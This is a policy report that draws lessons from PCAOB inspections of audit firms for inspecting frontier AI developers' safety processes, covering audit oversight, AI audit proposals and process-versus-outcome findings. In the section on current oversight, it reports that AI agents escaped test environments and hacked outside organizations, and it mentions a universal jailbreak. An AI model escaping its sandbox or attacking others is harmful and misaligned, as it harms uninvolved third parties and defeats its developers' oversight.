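# What inspections of audit firms teach about inspecting frontier AI developers' safety processes

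## How audit firms are inspected

In an audit firm inspection, a public regulator examines a firm that checks companies' published accounts. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does this work. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, to inspect and discipline the auditors of listed companies. It is legally a non-profit corporation, but it operates under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. In 2025, PCAOB staff inspected over 200 firms and reviewed more than 880 audits of listed companies and brokers (CAalley, 2026).

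The system has also become a model for people thinking about how to oversee AI. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration gathered public comments on AI accountability, and one idea it drew from them, in *Financial Assurance* (2024), was to set up oversight boards similar to the PCAOB. Whether that would be wise for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, depends partly on how well inspection has worked for auditors, and judging that requires knowing what the inspectors do.

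### Company, auditor, inspector

Tilden, an invented furniture retailer, has shares listed in New York. Its managers prepare its accounts, deciding how much revenue belongs to this year and what the unsold sofas in the warehouses are worth. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body, writes the accounting standards they follow, and the SEC recognizes those standards.

Managers have reasons to make the accounts look better than they are, so Tilden must also hire an independent audit firm, Marlow Reed (also fictional). Marlow Reed tests the claims that the managers have certified, often by sampling, but doesn't redo the accounts. It then signs an opinion on whether the accounts are sound. In many audits it also signs an opinion on "internal control over financial reporting", which means Tilden's own checks for keeping the accounts right, such as a rule that a second person approves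 every price change. An audit of one client for one year is called an engagement.

The PCAOB is the third layer, and its inspectors examine Marlow Reed, not Tilden. Foley & Lardner's *Notes from an evening with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, a law firm's account of a talk by PCAOB officials, describes the board as "the auditor of the auditors". The inspectors give their findings to the audit firm. No rule requires anyone to pass them on to Tilden's directors, even when the findings concern Tilden's own audit, so directors who want to know have to ask. The inspectors also see less of Tilden than the auditor did. They have the files the auditor kept and whatever Tilden has published, but no direct access to its managers or books.

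### Why public inspectors replaced peer review

Before 2002, American audit firms inspected each other. *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (Löhlein, 2016) traces the practice to the 1960s and 1970s, when a run of corporate collapses and frauds brought the profession under attack in Congress. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's association, responded in 1977 with a voluntary programme in which other accountants reviewed each participating firm's work at least every three years. Too few firms joined. The institute's members voted down a compulsory version, then accepted one in January 1988, while the SEC was threatening to start government inspections.

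A firm due for review could take a team assembled by the institute or choose another audit firm as its reviewer. More than 90% chose another firm. Some of the research that Löhlein collects points to problems with these reviews. Anantharaman found that firms that chose their reviewers got more favorable reviews than firms with an institute team, and Lennox and Pittman found that firms were more likely to change reviewers after a bad result. In a survey by Russell and Armitage, almost half of the firms admitted working on the selected files before handing them over, and a fifth had been able to choose which engagement the reviewer would see.

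Peer review did have some value, though. An early study by Wallace found no link between the type of reviewer and the result, and several others found that reviewed firms did better audits than unreviewed ones. The system ended after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, both of which Arthur Andersen had audited. Andersen's rival Deloitte & Touche had given it a clean peer review in the same year. Within months of the scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made the new board responsible for inspecting listed companies' auditors. Researchers have often described the change as a trade of expertise for independence, because the peer reviewers knew more about auditing but the public inspectors had less reason to be lenient.

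### One inspection, step by step

Under section 104 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, reprinted in OpenJurist's *15 USC 7214*, the board inspects a firm every year if it regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits 100 or fewer. The board can also order a special inspection at any time, on its own initiative or at the SEC's request. Inspectors are at the largest firms all year round, according to Foley & Lardner.

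An inspection has two parts, a review of individual audits and a review of the firm as a whole. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* explain that inspectors begin the first part by choosing which audits to review, usually the most recent ones. The firm has no say in the choice, and the statute lets inspectors choose an audit even if it is the subject of a lawsuit.

Most choices follow risk. The inspectors look for clients whose accounts seem likelier than most to contain a serious error, and add some audits at random so that firms can't predict the list. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) gives the mix for one large firm. Of 64 audits, the inspectors chose 48 by risk and 12 at random. A "target team" that follows emerging topics chose the last four; in 2025 it was looking at, among other things, audit work that the firm had sent to offshore service centres. (The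 law firm's note tells directors that the PCAOB doesn't pick at random. For nearly one in five of these audits, it did.)

Inspectors review only the areas of an audit that look complex, important or prone to repeated mistakes. They very often choose revenue, which they reviewed in 51 of the 64 Deloitte audits, while they reviewed inventory in 22. For each area, they read the working papers, which record what the auditor tested and concluded, and interview the people who did the work. The PCAOB's inspection rules, *Section 4. Inspections*, require a firm and its staff to give inspectors access to any record they hold, allow copying, and answer questions orally or in writing.

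The second track covers the firm's quality control system, meaning the firm-wide policies, incentives, training and checks that should make each audit sound. Inspectors interview the firm's leaders, may read a sample of partners' personnel files, and examine whether pay and promotion reward audit quality or sales. They look at how the firm decides which clients to accept. They may also review an audit that the firm's internal inspectors have reviewed, to see whether both teams found the same problems. The 2026 procedures still refer to an old quality control standard, QC 20. In August, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000* (Hagy, 2026) gave December 15, 2026 as the effective date of a new standard, QC 1000. The board voted in September to ease the new standard's requirements, according to *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard* (Cohn, 2026).

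Suppose the inspectors think Marlow Reed skipped a test it should have done. They raise it with the firm first and may look at more documents. If they still see a problem, they describe it on a "comment form", and the firm may reply in writing. The PCAOB then decides whether to include the matter in the report. Meanwhile, Marlow Reed may do the missing work or tell Tilden that its accounts need correcting. The finding may still appear in the report, because the PCAOB is judging what the firm had done when it signed.

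The firm next sees a draft of the report and has 30 days to respond. After reading the response, the board can adopt the draft, revise it, or have the inspectors do more work. It attaches the firm's response, without anything confidential, to the final report and sends the report to the firm, the SEC and the relevant state regulators. The firm can ask the SEC to review points it still disputes. A public version of the report follows. The process is slow. The 2025 inspection of Deloitte mostly covered accounts for financial years ending in 2024, and the report is dated May 21, 2026.

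Punishment is a separate process from inspection. Inspectors who find a possible violation can refer it to the PCAOB's enforcement division, the SEC or another authority, and the board can open an investigation or a disciplinary case.

### The parts of a report

The PCAOB calls a failure to meet a professional standard or rule a deficiency, and it sorts deficiencies into parts with unhelpful names.

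Part I.A contains the serious findings about individual audits, in which the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence. For example, Marlow Reed accepts Tilden's figure for furniture in six warehouses after checking the stock in one of them, and does nothing else to establish that the rest exists. This is a Part I.A finding even if all the furniture is there, because Marlow Reed had no good basis for saying so.

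Real findings are similar. The PCAOB's (2026) report on its 2025 inspection of KPMG describes a client that held certain assets for customers, with the passwords to them stored on mobile devices. KPMG had identified a fraud risk here. It tested the client's control over the assets by watching transactions after the end of the financial year, but did nothing further to check that the client had the devices and passwords at year end, the date that mattered.

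The board lists audits with an incorrect opinion first in Part I.A. In these cases, the inspection led the client to correct accounts it had already published (a restatement), or led the auditor to withdraw or revise its opinion on the client's controls. Neither the Deloitte nor the KPMG report for 2025 includes any.

Part I.B lists breaches of the board's standards and rules other than missing evidence for the opinion. An example would be if Marlow Reed found some small errors, Tilden declined to fix them, and Marlow Reed forgot to tell the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the audit. The breaches seem to vary in seriousness. Deloitte's Part I.B includes a form that the firm filed late, while KPMG's includes an audit report that described procedures the firm had not performed.

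Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the independence rules, which are meant to stop auditors from having a stake in the companies they audit. A manager on the Tilden audit who owns Tilden shares would belong here. Inspectors find some of these cases, and many come from the firm's own monitoring. Deloitte reported 110 instances across 67 clients for a 12-month period, and KPMG reported 19 across 17. The PCAOB points out that the number may reflect a firm's size and how well it monitors itself. Closer monitoring finds more breaches, so KPMG's lower count doesn't show that it is the more independent firm.

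Part II covers criticisms of the firm's quality control system rather than of single audits. Suppose inspectors find skimped stock checks in four Marlow Reed audits and trace them to a bonus scheme that rewards partners for finishing under budget. They would criticize the bonus scheme in Part II, and the public would read about it only if the firm failed to fix it within 12 months. In the public version of the Deloitte report, Part II is a few paragraphs of general explanation, and a reader cannot tell from them whether the inspectors had any criticisms.

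### What a report is not

The many disclaimers in the PCAOB's inspection reports are worth taking literally. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* says that a report is not a "balanced report card or overall rating tool". It lists failures and gives no credit for good work. It also offers no assurance about audits, or parts of audits, that the inspectors didn't review. Inspectors mostly choose audits where they expect to find problems, so the selection is not a representative sample of the firm's work. The mix of audits also varies by year and by firm, so the board cautions that results may not be comparable over time or between firms.

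A Part I.A finding doesn't establish that the client's accounts were wrong. Inspectors often can't know whether they were, because they have only the auditor's records. The finding also isn't a legal verdict on the auditor.

The board also tells readers not to infer anything about a firm's quality control system from the deficiencies in Part I, however many there are, although its own inspectors use those deficiencies, along with other work, to assess the system. In June 2026, the PCAOB's chairman, Logothetis, said that the board infers conclusions about the wider system from a "non-statistical sample" of audits, "with relatively limited direct testing of the system itself" (*PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*). Logothetis considers this a weakness of the current method.

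People still rank audit firms by their inspection results. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* compares the four largest firms by deficiency rate, the share of inspected engagements with a Part I.A finding. For 2025 it gives 5% for both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% for PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% for KPMG. Deloitte's 5% is three audits out of 64, so two more audits with a Part I.A finding would have raised its rate to 8%.

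### Inspectors in other countries

Foreign firms that audit US-listed companies must also register with the PCAOB. It has inspected firms in more than 50 jurisdictions outside the United States, often alongside the local regulator. Its rules let it rely on a local inspection to the degree that it trusts the local system's independence and rigour.

In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) inspects audits and assesses firms' quality systems. It also gives each inspected audit one of four grades, which the PCAOB declines to do. The FRC's *Key Findings and Good Practice Report* lists these grades from "Good" downwards. The Canadian Public Accountability Board inspects the firms that audit companies with securities on the Canadian markets. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) brings national inspectors together and surveys their results each year. Accounting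 Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that findings in the 2025 survey were lower than in 2014, when the counts began, but had been rising again since 2022.

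## How AI developers are checked today, and how far the comparison with audit firms holds

As of December 2026, no public body routinely inspects frontier AI developers the way the PCAOB inspects large audit firms. Governments have some powers to investigate, and some companies let outsiders test their models before release. Most of these arrangements are less than a year old, and several are voluntary.

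### Who can examine a developer

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. The EU's AI Act sets rules on transparency and risk reduction for developers of general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can investigate suspected breaches and fine developers up to 3% of annual sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models itself and restrict their access to the market.

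The Commission may soon use these powers. Over the summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked other organizations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies.

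The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both took place during testing. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Act doesn't apply, the Commission has little say over the stage at which these models caused harm. Even if it does, the Commission would be investigating in response to a hack, whereas the PCAOB inspects Deloitte every year whether or not anyone suspects wrongdoing.

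In the United States, the states have acted first. Since January, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, meaning their rules for testing models and responding to risk, and to report serious incidents within 15 days (Gadinis 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues 2026) describes the idea behind the law as having companies, which know the most about the technology, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies get the power to check their claims. The law has inspired similar frameworks in Illinois and in New York, whose version is the RAISE Act. Government checking still needs work, and Singer and colleagues want California to build up its capacity for evaluation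 and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

California added two laws about AI auditors on September 9, which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarizes. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent AI verification organizations. AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That definition is close to what this report means by inspecting a safety process, but the registry doesn't have to exist for more than two years.

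On September 29, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a voluntary federal accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether the models do what their developers intend). An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

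A listed company like Tilden, the furniture retailer, oversees its accounts in almost exactly this way, with controls, internal auditors, an external auditor and an audit committee. But the accord has no equivalent of the PCAOB. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcing the commitments.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by January 31, 2027. A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has settled what the auditor should check. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force behind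 these deadlines, has also told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Some outside review already happens, and Gadinis gives two examples. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards that works on almost any request) and published the result. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to unreleased models at four companies for a month in the spring. These are mainly tests of models, which can show that a safeguard fails but not much about why the company thought it would work. METR came closer to examining a company's reasoning in October, when it reviewed part of a risk report that Anthropic had written about its own models. Still, Gadinis thinks the main gap is that "nobody independent checks that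 the process happened", and that seems generally right.

### What Congress is considering

Congress has not yet passed a law on any of this. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. One of them would require outside audits of advanced AI developers.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more serious proposals that were out by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ over who would evaluate the models. The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used internally or released. The MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a release, and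 the FRONTIER Act both rely on independent verification organizations instead. SAFE would also require models to meet safety standards set by the government, while FRONTIER has no binding federal standards. Most of SAFE would take 18 months to come into effect, which Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem.

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than FRONTIER and argues that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that evaluators would need no license under the draft.

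### Four levels of assurance

All of these schemes use words like "audit" and "evaluation" without specifying how much an audit would establish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to specify this, though several of its authors work for organizations that evaluate AI systems and so have some stake in the market they propose. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information.

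They want auditors to look at the whole company because even an unreleased model can do harm, as the summer's hacks illustrate. Auditors would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behavior, the theft of models or user data, and social harms such as addiction.

The proposal then sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. Suppose Brackwater, an invented AI developer, says that its new model won't help anyone attack a power grid, and that its staff tested this properly before release.

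At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what Brackwater provides, and its conclusions mostly concern one system. An outsider can believe that the model behaved as reported in the auditor's tests, assuming Brackwater described the model and its safeguards honestly. The outsider learns little about how Brackwater is run. Brundage and colleagues call this level the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI generally.

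At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and takes a broader view of company-level risks. The auditor might read the records of who approved the release and what objections they heard. An outsider could then believe that Brackwater's safety process exists roughly as the company describes it, because someone independent saw evidence of it. AAL-2 is the proposal's near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

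At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted and examines the company's systems, processes and risks more fully, so outsiders could trust the conclusions without relying much on Brackwater's good faith. The auditor might still miss a serious deception. The auditor can rule that out only at AAL-4, so someone who thinks Brackwater is lying could accept the result only at that level. Neither level is feasible yet, for technical and organizational reasons.

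Every audit anyone can do today therefore depends to some extent on the developer's honesty. A company could truthfully announce that it had passed an independent audit at any of the four levels, and readers couldn't tell from the announcement which level it was. For this reason, the proposal recommends that every audit report state its level.

### Two versions of the comparison

People who say that AI needs its own PCAOB can mean two quite different things.

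In one version, called direct inspection here, Brackwater has the role of the audit firm Marlow Reed. It does the safety work on each model and judges that the model is fit to use. State inspectors choose a release, read the records, interview the staff, and assess whether Brackwater had enough evidence when it made that judgment. The equivalent of a Part I.A finding would be that Brackwater did not have enough evidence, whether or not the model later hurt anyone.

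In the other version, layered inspection, Brackwater takes Tilden's place as the company under audit. Linden, an outside evaluator (also invented), takes Marlow Reed's place and checks Brackwater's safety claims, and the state inspects Linden.

| Rule or proposal | Who examines the developer | Who examines the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct inspection** | | |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | No private examiner |
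| California's SB 53 | State bodies, checking the developer's disclosures | No private examiner |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | No private examiner |
| **Layered inspection** | | |
| Brundage and colleagues | Private auditors | A PCAOB-style non-profit whose standards the government approves |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Verification organizations and auditors | State criteria for designation, and a registry by 2029 |
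| MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Independent verification organizations | A Commerce Department regulator sets up the system |
| **Outside auditors without the inspector** | | |
| White House accord | An auditor that the developer hires | Nobody |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators | No license needed |

The comparison with audit firms is inexact in places. SB 53 gives the state something to verify but doesn't set up regular inspections. California's registry will control who may do an audit. The PCAOB also registers American audit firms, but its inspectors then read the firms' files. Gadinis wrote in September that California had "registered the inspectors", but the registry doesn't exist yet, and it will list auditors, not inspectors, with nobody yet committed to inspecting them.

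The accord is the clearest case of layered inspection with the top layer missing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and at the moment no one does. Schellman sells AI assurance, so Desai is asking for supervision of a business that includes her own. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Trump as saying of the accord, "They're going to be policing each other". Taken literally, that would be peer review, the system that the PCAOB replaced. But the accord has the companies meet to agree on standards, and has no provision for checking each other's work.

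The lessons from audit firms depend on whether inspection is direct or layered. Under direct inspection, research on how audit firms react to inspectors applies to developers, since both are inspected. Under layered inspection, the same research applies to the evaluators, and any benefit to the developer's own safety is indirect, just as a better audit by Marlow Reed would improve Tilden's accounts indirectly.

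Direct inspection of an AI developer would also differ from inspection of an audit firm in two ways. Brackwater built the model it is judging and makes money by releasing it, whereas Marlow Reed made no money from selling sofas. This suggests that Brackwater is more tempted to judge generously than an auditor is. On the other hand, a state inspector inside Brackwater could test the model, while PCAOB inspectors can't go through Tilden's books, so an AI inspector would be less confined to paperwork.

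The case for layers is mostly about expertise. Brundage and colleagues don't want to rely entirely on governments to have the skill and agility the work requires. The drawback is that an inspector who reads Linden's file on Brackwater learns only about what Linden thought to look for. A government could combine layers with direct inspection, and a developer that sells in Europe and has signed the accord may soon face both the Commission and a hired auditor.

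### Standards

Both versions borrow from audit inspection, and AI shares only some of its features. The most obvious gap is in standards. When a PCAOB inspector says that Marlow Reed visited too few warehouses, the inspector can point to a written auditing standard. Separate accounting standards cover how Tilden should have accounted for its inventory. AI has no settled standard for how thoroughly someone must check a model before saying it is safe, or for how safe the model must be.

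Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. According to Xinhua, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws partly because national and international standards were still developing. Although they disagree about whether government should do more, both critics see the standards as unsettled.

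An inspector could still hold a developer to its own published framework, which would be a useful way to catch a company that didn't do what it said. But suppose one developer promises ten tests and skips one, while another promises three and runs them all. The first would have a deficiency and the second a clean record, even though the first ran more tests. Until developers share common standards, comparing them by deficiency rate, which is already unreliable for audit firms, would be close to meaningless, and publishing the comparisons would reward companies for promising less.

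An independent standard-setter for AI might take decades to establish, if accounting is a guide. Gadinis, a law professor, proposes one modeled on accounting, which he thinks solved the problem fifty years ago, but the dates he gives suggest a slower process. The accounting profession set up its international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for a quarter of a century. The committee separated from the industry that paid for it only in 2001, after the SEC had refused to recognize its rules, and a monitoring board of regulators followed in 2009. An arrangement in which AI companies meet to write their own standards looks a lot like the accounting committee in 1973.

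### How many things there are to inspect

The PCAOB reviews hundreds of audits a year. The audits differ but are similar enough to sample and count. Frontier developers release only a handful of major models a year.

With so few releases to inspect, an inspector can learn very little from a clean record. Suppose Brackwater makes four major releases a year and, on average, skimps on the safety work for one in four. If the failures are independent, an inspector who examines all four releases and never misses a failure still has a chance of 0.75⁴, or about 32%, of finding nothing wrong that year. At an audit firm with the same failure rate and as many inspected audits as Deloitte's 64, the chance would be about one in a hundred million.

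The audit lessons about sampling, random selection and trends in rates mostly don't transfer to model releases. An inspector with four releases to review can examine all of them. Small numbers also limit layered inspection, since an evaluator that works with four companies has few engagements to inspect.

The premise might still hold if inspectors examined a smaller unit. A developer makes many smaller safety decisions, such as approving a change to a safeguard or deciding whether an odd result needs follow-up. An inspector could sample those much as the PCAOB samples audits. But these decisions vary a lot in importance, and no one has yet settled which to count.

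### Records

An audit file exists partly so that someone who did not work on the audit can check it later. Auditors have a duty to record what they did, so if Marlow Reed's file does not show that anyone visited a warehouse, the PCAOB can treat that evidence as missing.

In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) argued in August that the FRONTIER Act lacked truly independent verification and a requirement to keep records made at the time of the work, without which oversight begins too late. (Rep. Lori Trahan has since revised the bill.) The worry seems well founded. If Brackwater has no duty to record why it released a model, an inspector who finds nothing in the file can't tell whether the company overlooked the risk or considered it without taking notes. Staff can reconstruct their reasons afterwards, but by then they will know how things turned out.

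Developers hold plenty of potential evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see, among other things, model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Much of this is probably more detailed than anything in an audit file. But while the PCAOB's rules require audit firms to show inspectors any record they hold, AI developers usually grant outsiders access under individually negotiated contracts, and can influence the timing, the scope and whether anyone publishes the results. The lessons from audit inspections about judging past work from the file therefore depend on developers having a duty to keep records and inspectors having a right to read them. A legislature could create both, but it could not fix the shortage of models.

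### A few large firms, and who pays them

Four firms dominate the audits of large listed companies, and six companies signed the accord. Because AI development is also concentrated in a few powerful firms, most of the lessons from audit regulation about dealing with the same firms year after year apply to AI developers too. Everyone involved knows that closing one of these firms, or blocking its products for long, would be a drastic step in either industry.

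The comparison fails for the evaluators. An audit firm that the PCAOB inspects every year has more than 100 listed clients, so losing Tilden would shrink its client list by less than 1%. If Linden worked for all six signatories, losing Brackwater would mean losing a sixth of its frontier clients. Marlow Reed can therefore risk annoying Tilden, but Linden may find it harder to risk annoying Brackwater, which is also likely to be much bigger and richer than Linden.

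That worsens the old problem of clients paying their own auditors. Under the accord the developer hires its auditor, just as Tilden hires Marlow Reed, so the audit lessons about this conflict of interest apply fairly strongly to layered inspection. In peer review, too, audit firms that picked their own reviewers got kinder reviews. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors because those who do the work properly will otherwise lose business to those who don't. The author has an obvious interest in such rules, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a developer free to choose between a thorough auditor and a cheap, quick one gets the same headline from either.

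Brundage and colleagues would standardize the terms of engagement so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor, impose cooling-off periods on people who move between auditors and developers, and require auditors to disclose their financial ties. They also call for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that depend less on the company being audited. The accord, as reported, includes none of these measures.

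When inspectors examine a developer directly, there is no paying client, so the audit lessons about fees don't apply. The pressure on the people judging a model comes from inside the developer, because they work for the company that wants to sell it.

### Who gets hurt

The basic argument for inspecting auditors is that a bad audit hurts people who had no part in arranging it. Tilden's managers choose the numbers, and investors who rely on those numbers lose money. This premise holds at least as well for AI. Hugging Face, for example, did not agree to take part in OpenAI's testing. If anything, the case for public involvement is stronger for AI than for auditing, because investors choose to buy shares and can sell them.

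This difference undercuts the audit lessons about what happens when a regulator publishes its findings. In auditing, publication can work through people who have some leverage. Tilden's directors can read that Marlow Reed did poor work and hire another auditor, and investors can pay less for Tilden's shares. A person whose hospital or bank gets hacked by an escaped AI agent may never have been a customer of the developer, and so may have no business to take elsewhere. Customers may care about safety for their own reasons, but they could also be happy with a product that is useful to them and dangerous to other people.

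Lawsuits could fill some of the gap. According to Duball, OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". SAFE would go further and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Nobody yet knows how the courts will treat these cases, so a published finding about an AI developer may not cost it much.

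### Speed

Inspection reports on audit firms, like the one on Deloitte, can appear more than a year after the financial years they cover. This delay is tolerable because an audit doesn't change after the auditor signs it.

An AI system changes as developers adjust the model and the software around it, and as people find new uses for it. Brundage and colleagues say that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They want each conclusion to come with a list of its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. A PCAOB-style report that arrived a year or more after the work would often describe a system that the developer had already replaced. Audit firms also get 12 months to address a criticism of their quality control before the public hears about it. For an AI developer, that could be longer than the useful life of the model that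 prompted the criticism.

The audit timetable is therefore the part of the system least worth copying. The proposal instead combines automated monitoring of whatever changes constantly, a review after each big event such as a new release or a serious incident, and periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A bonus scheme that rewards staff for shipping on time, for example, can outlast several generations of models, and inspectors of audit firms have examined bonus schemes for two decades.

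## Findings about process and findings about outcomes

A process finding is that someone did not do the work as required, whether or not anything went wrong afterwards. An outcome finding is that the result was wrong, for example because a company's accounts contained a large error or an AI system hurt someone.

Inspectors of audit firms mostly produce process findings. For example, Marlow Reed received a Part I.A finding for checking only one of Tilden's six warehouses, and that finding would stand even if all the furniture were there.

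Audit regulators deliberately inspect whether auditors followed the standards, rather than whether the accounts contain errors. *The State of Audit Quality*, by Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, cites an explanation that IFIAR, the international forum of audit regulators, gave in 2016. Managers are responsible for the accounts, so errors in them mostly reflect on the managers. The standards exist to put an auditor in a position to catch any serious error.

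Critics think this approach no longer focuses on whether the accounts are right, which is what investors care about. The same dispute is likely to arise over AI, where an inspector will usually examine a developer that has not yet caused a disaster.

### Four combinations

Work can be good or bad, and so can results, which gives four cases.

| | The accounts are right | The accounts are wrong |
|---|---|---|
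| **The auditor did enough** | Marlow Reed checks all six warehouses, and the furniture is there | Marlow Reed checks all six, but Tilden's managers forged the papers showing who owns the furniture |
| **The auditor did too little** | Marlow Reed checks one warehouse, and the furniture is in all six | Marlow Reed checks one warehouse, and two of the others are empty |

The choice between judging process and judging outcomes matters only when the auditor does enough work but the accounts are wrong, or does too little but the accounts are right. An inspector would report a problem under either approach if the auditor did too little and the accounts were wrong, and under neither if the auditor did enough and the accounts were right.

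An auditor who does enough work can still miss a good forgery. An audit offers "reasonable assurance", a high level of confidence but not certainty. A regulator who judged only by outcomes would blame Marlow Reed for missing the forged papers, but a PCAOB inspector who found the work sound would not.

Process inspection exists mainly to catch skimped audits of accounts that happen to be accurate. Doxey and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which an auditor does almost nothing and signs a standard clean opinion. Most companies' accounts are sound, so the opinion is probably correct. Judged by that result alone, the auditor is as good as a thorough one and costs less.

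Doxey and colleagues answer that people worry about the idle auditor's future inaccuracy, because this auditor would certainly miss any error. They conclude that quality means how accurately and reliably audits identify material misstatements (errors big enough to matter to investors), and that process is only a means to that. This seems right as a definition, but it is less helpful to a regulator who has to decide what to do about the idle auditor this year, before any errors turn up.

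Similarly, Brackwater could skip its test of whether a new AI model helps people attack power grids and release the model, which turns out to be no help in such attacks.

### The case against process findings

PCAOB inspectors faulted 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The board's chair at the time called the rate "unacceptably high", and US senators called it "atrocious". If nearly half of audits were really that bad, many of the audited accounts would probably be wrong.

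The profession replies that there are very few. Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), a statement from a body that represents the audit firms, points out that only one of 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. (The 312 are presumably audits by the six largest networks, since the PCAOB reviewed more than 880 audits in all that year.)

Comparing the 46% with the one in 312 is a bit misleading, because they come from different years and probably different groups of firms, and deficiency rates fell in between. Doxey and colleagues have a better comparison. Between August 2004 and July 2021, PCAOB inspectors found 4,412 deficient audits and uncovered 233 restatements, about one for every 19 deficient audits.

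Doxey and colleagues also looked at the whole US market from 2005 to 2022, counting a year's accounts as materially wrong if the company later had to withdraw and correct them. The rate was about 8.5% for 2005, fell below 5% by 2007, and has recently been around 1% to 2%. Auditors now seem to be well within the 5% that textbooks often treat as acceptable. Weighted by companies' market value, the recent rate is below 0.5%. Share price falls around restatement announcements averaged about 0.025% of the market's value a year, which they call economically trivial.

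Doxey and colleagues asked 17 members of audit committees, which hire auditors, to make 12 choices, each between two imaginary audit teams. The teams differed in the accuracy of their past opinions and in five other respects, including their inspection records. Accuracy explained the choices best, though good communication was statistically tied with it. Of 20 members interviewed, 19 thought audit quality was high.

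In this experiment, however, only five of the 17 directors chose the team with the more accurate record when it was worse on all five other measures. Directors may care most about accuracy but doubt that they can judge it from a team's past record alone. The interviews are weaker evidence because the directors interviewed were praising auditors they oversee.

### What a lack of restatements can show

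The profession's argument assumes that a failed audit leads to a restatement. That happens only if someone finds the error, and researchers disagree widely about how often anyone does.

Doxey and colleagues review several estimates of unreported errors. Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied former clients of Arthur Andersen, whose accounts came under extra scrutiny after the firm collapsed, and concluded that 41% of companies had been materially misstating their accounts before the 2002 reforms. Zakolyukina estimates from a model that between 2% and 22% of chief executives misstate earnings each year, though by small amounts.

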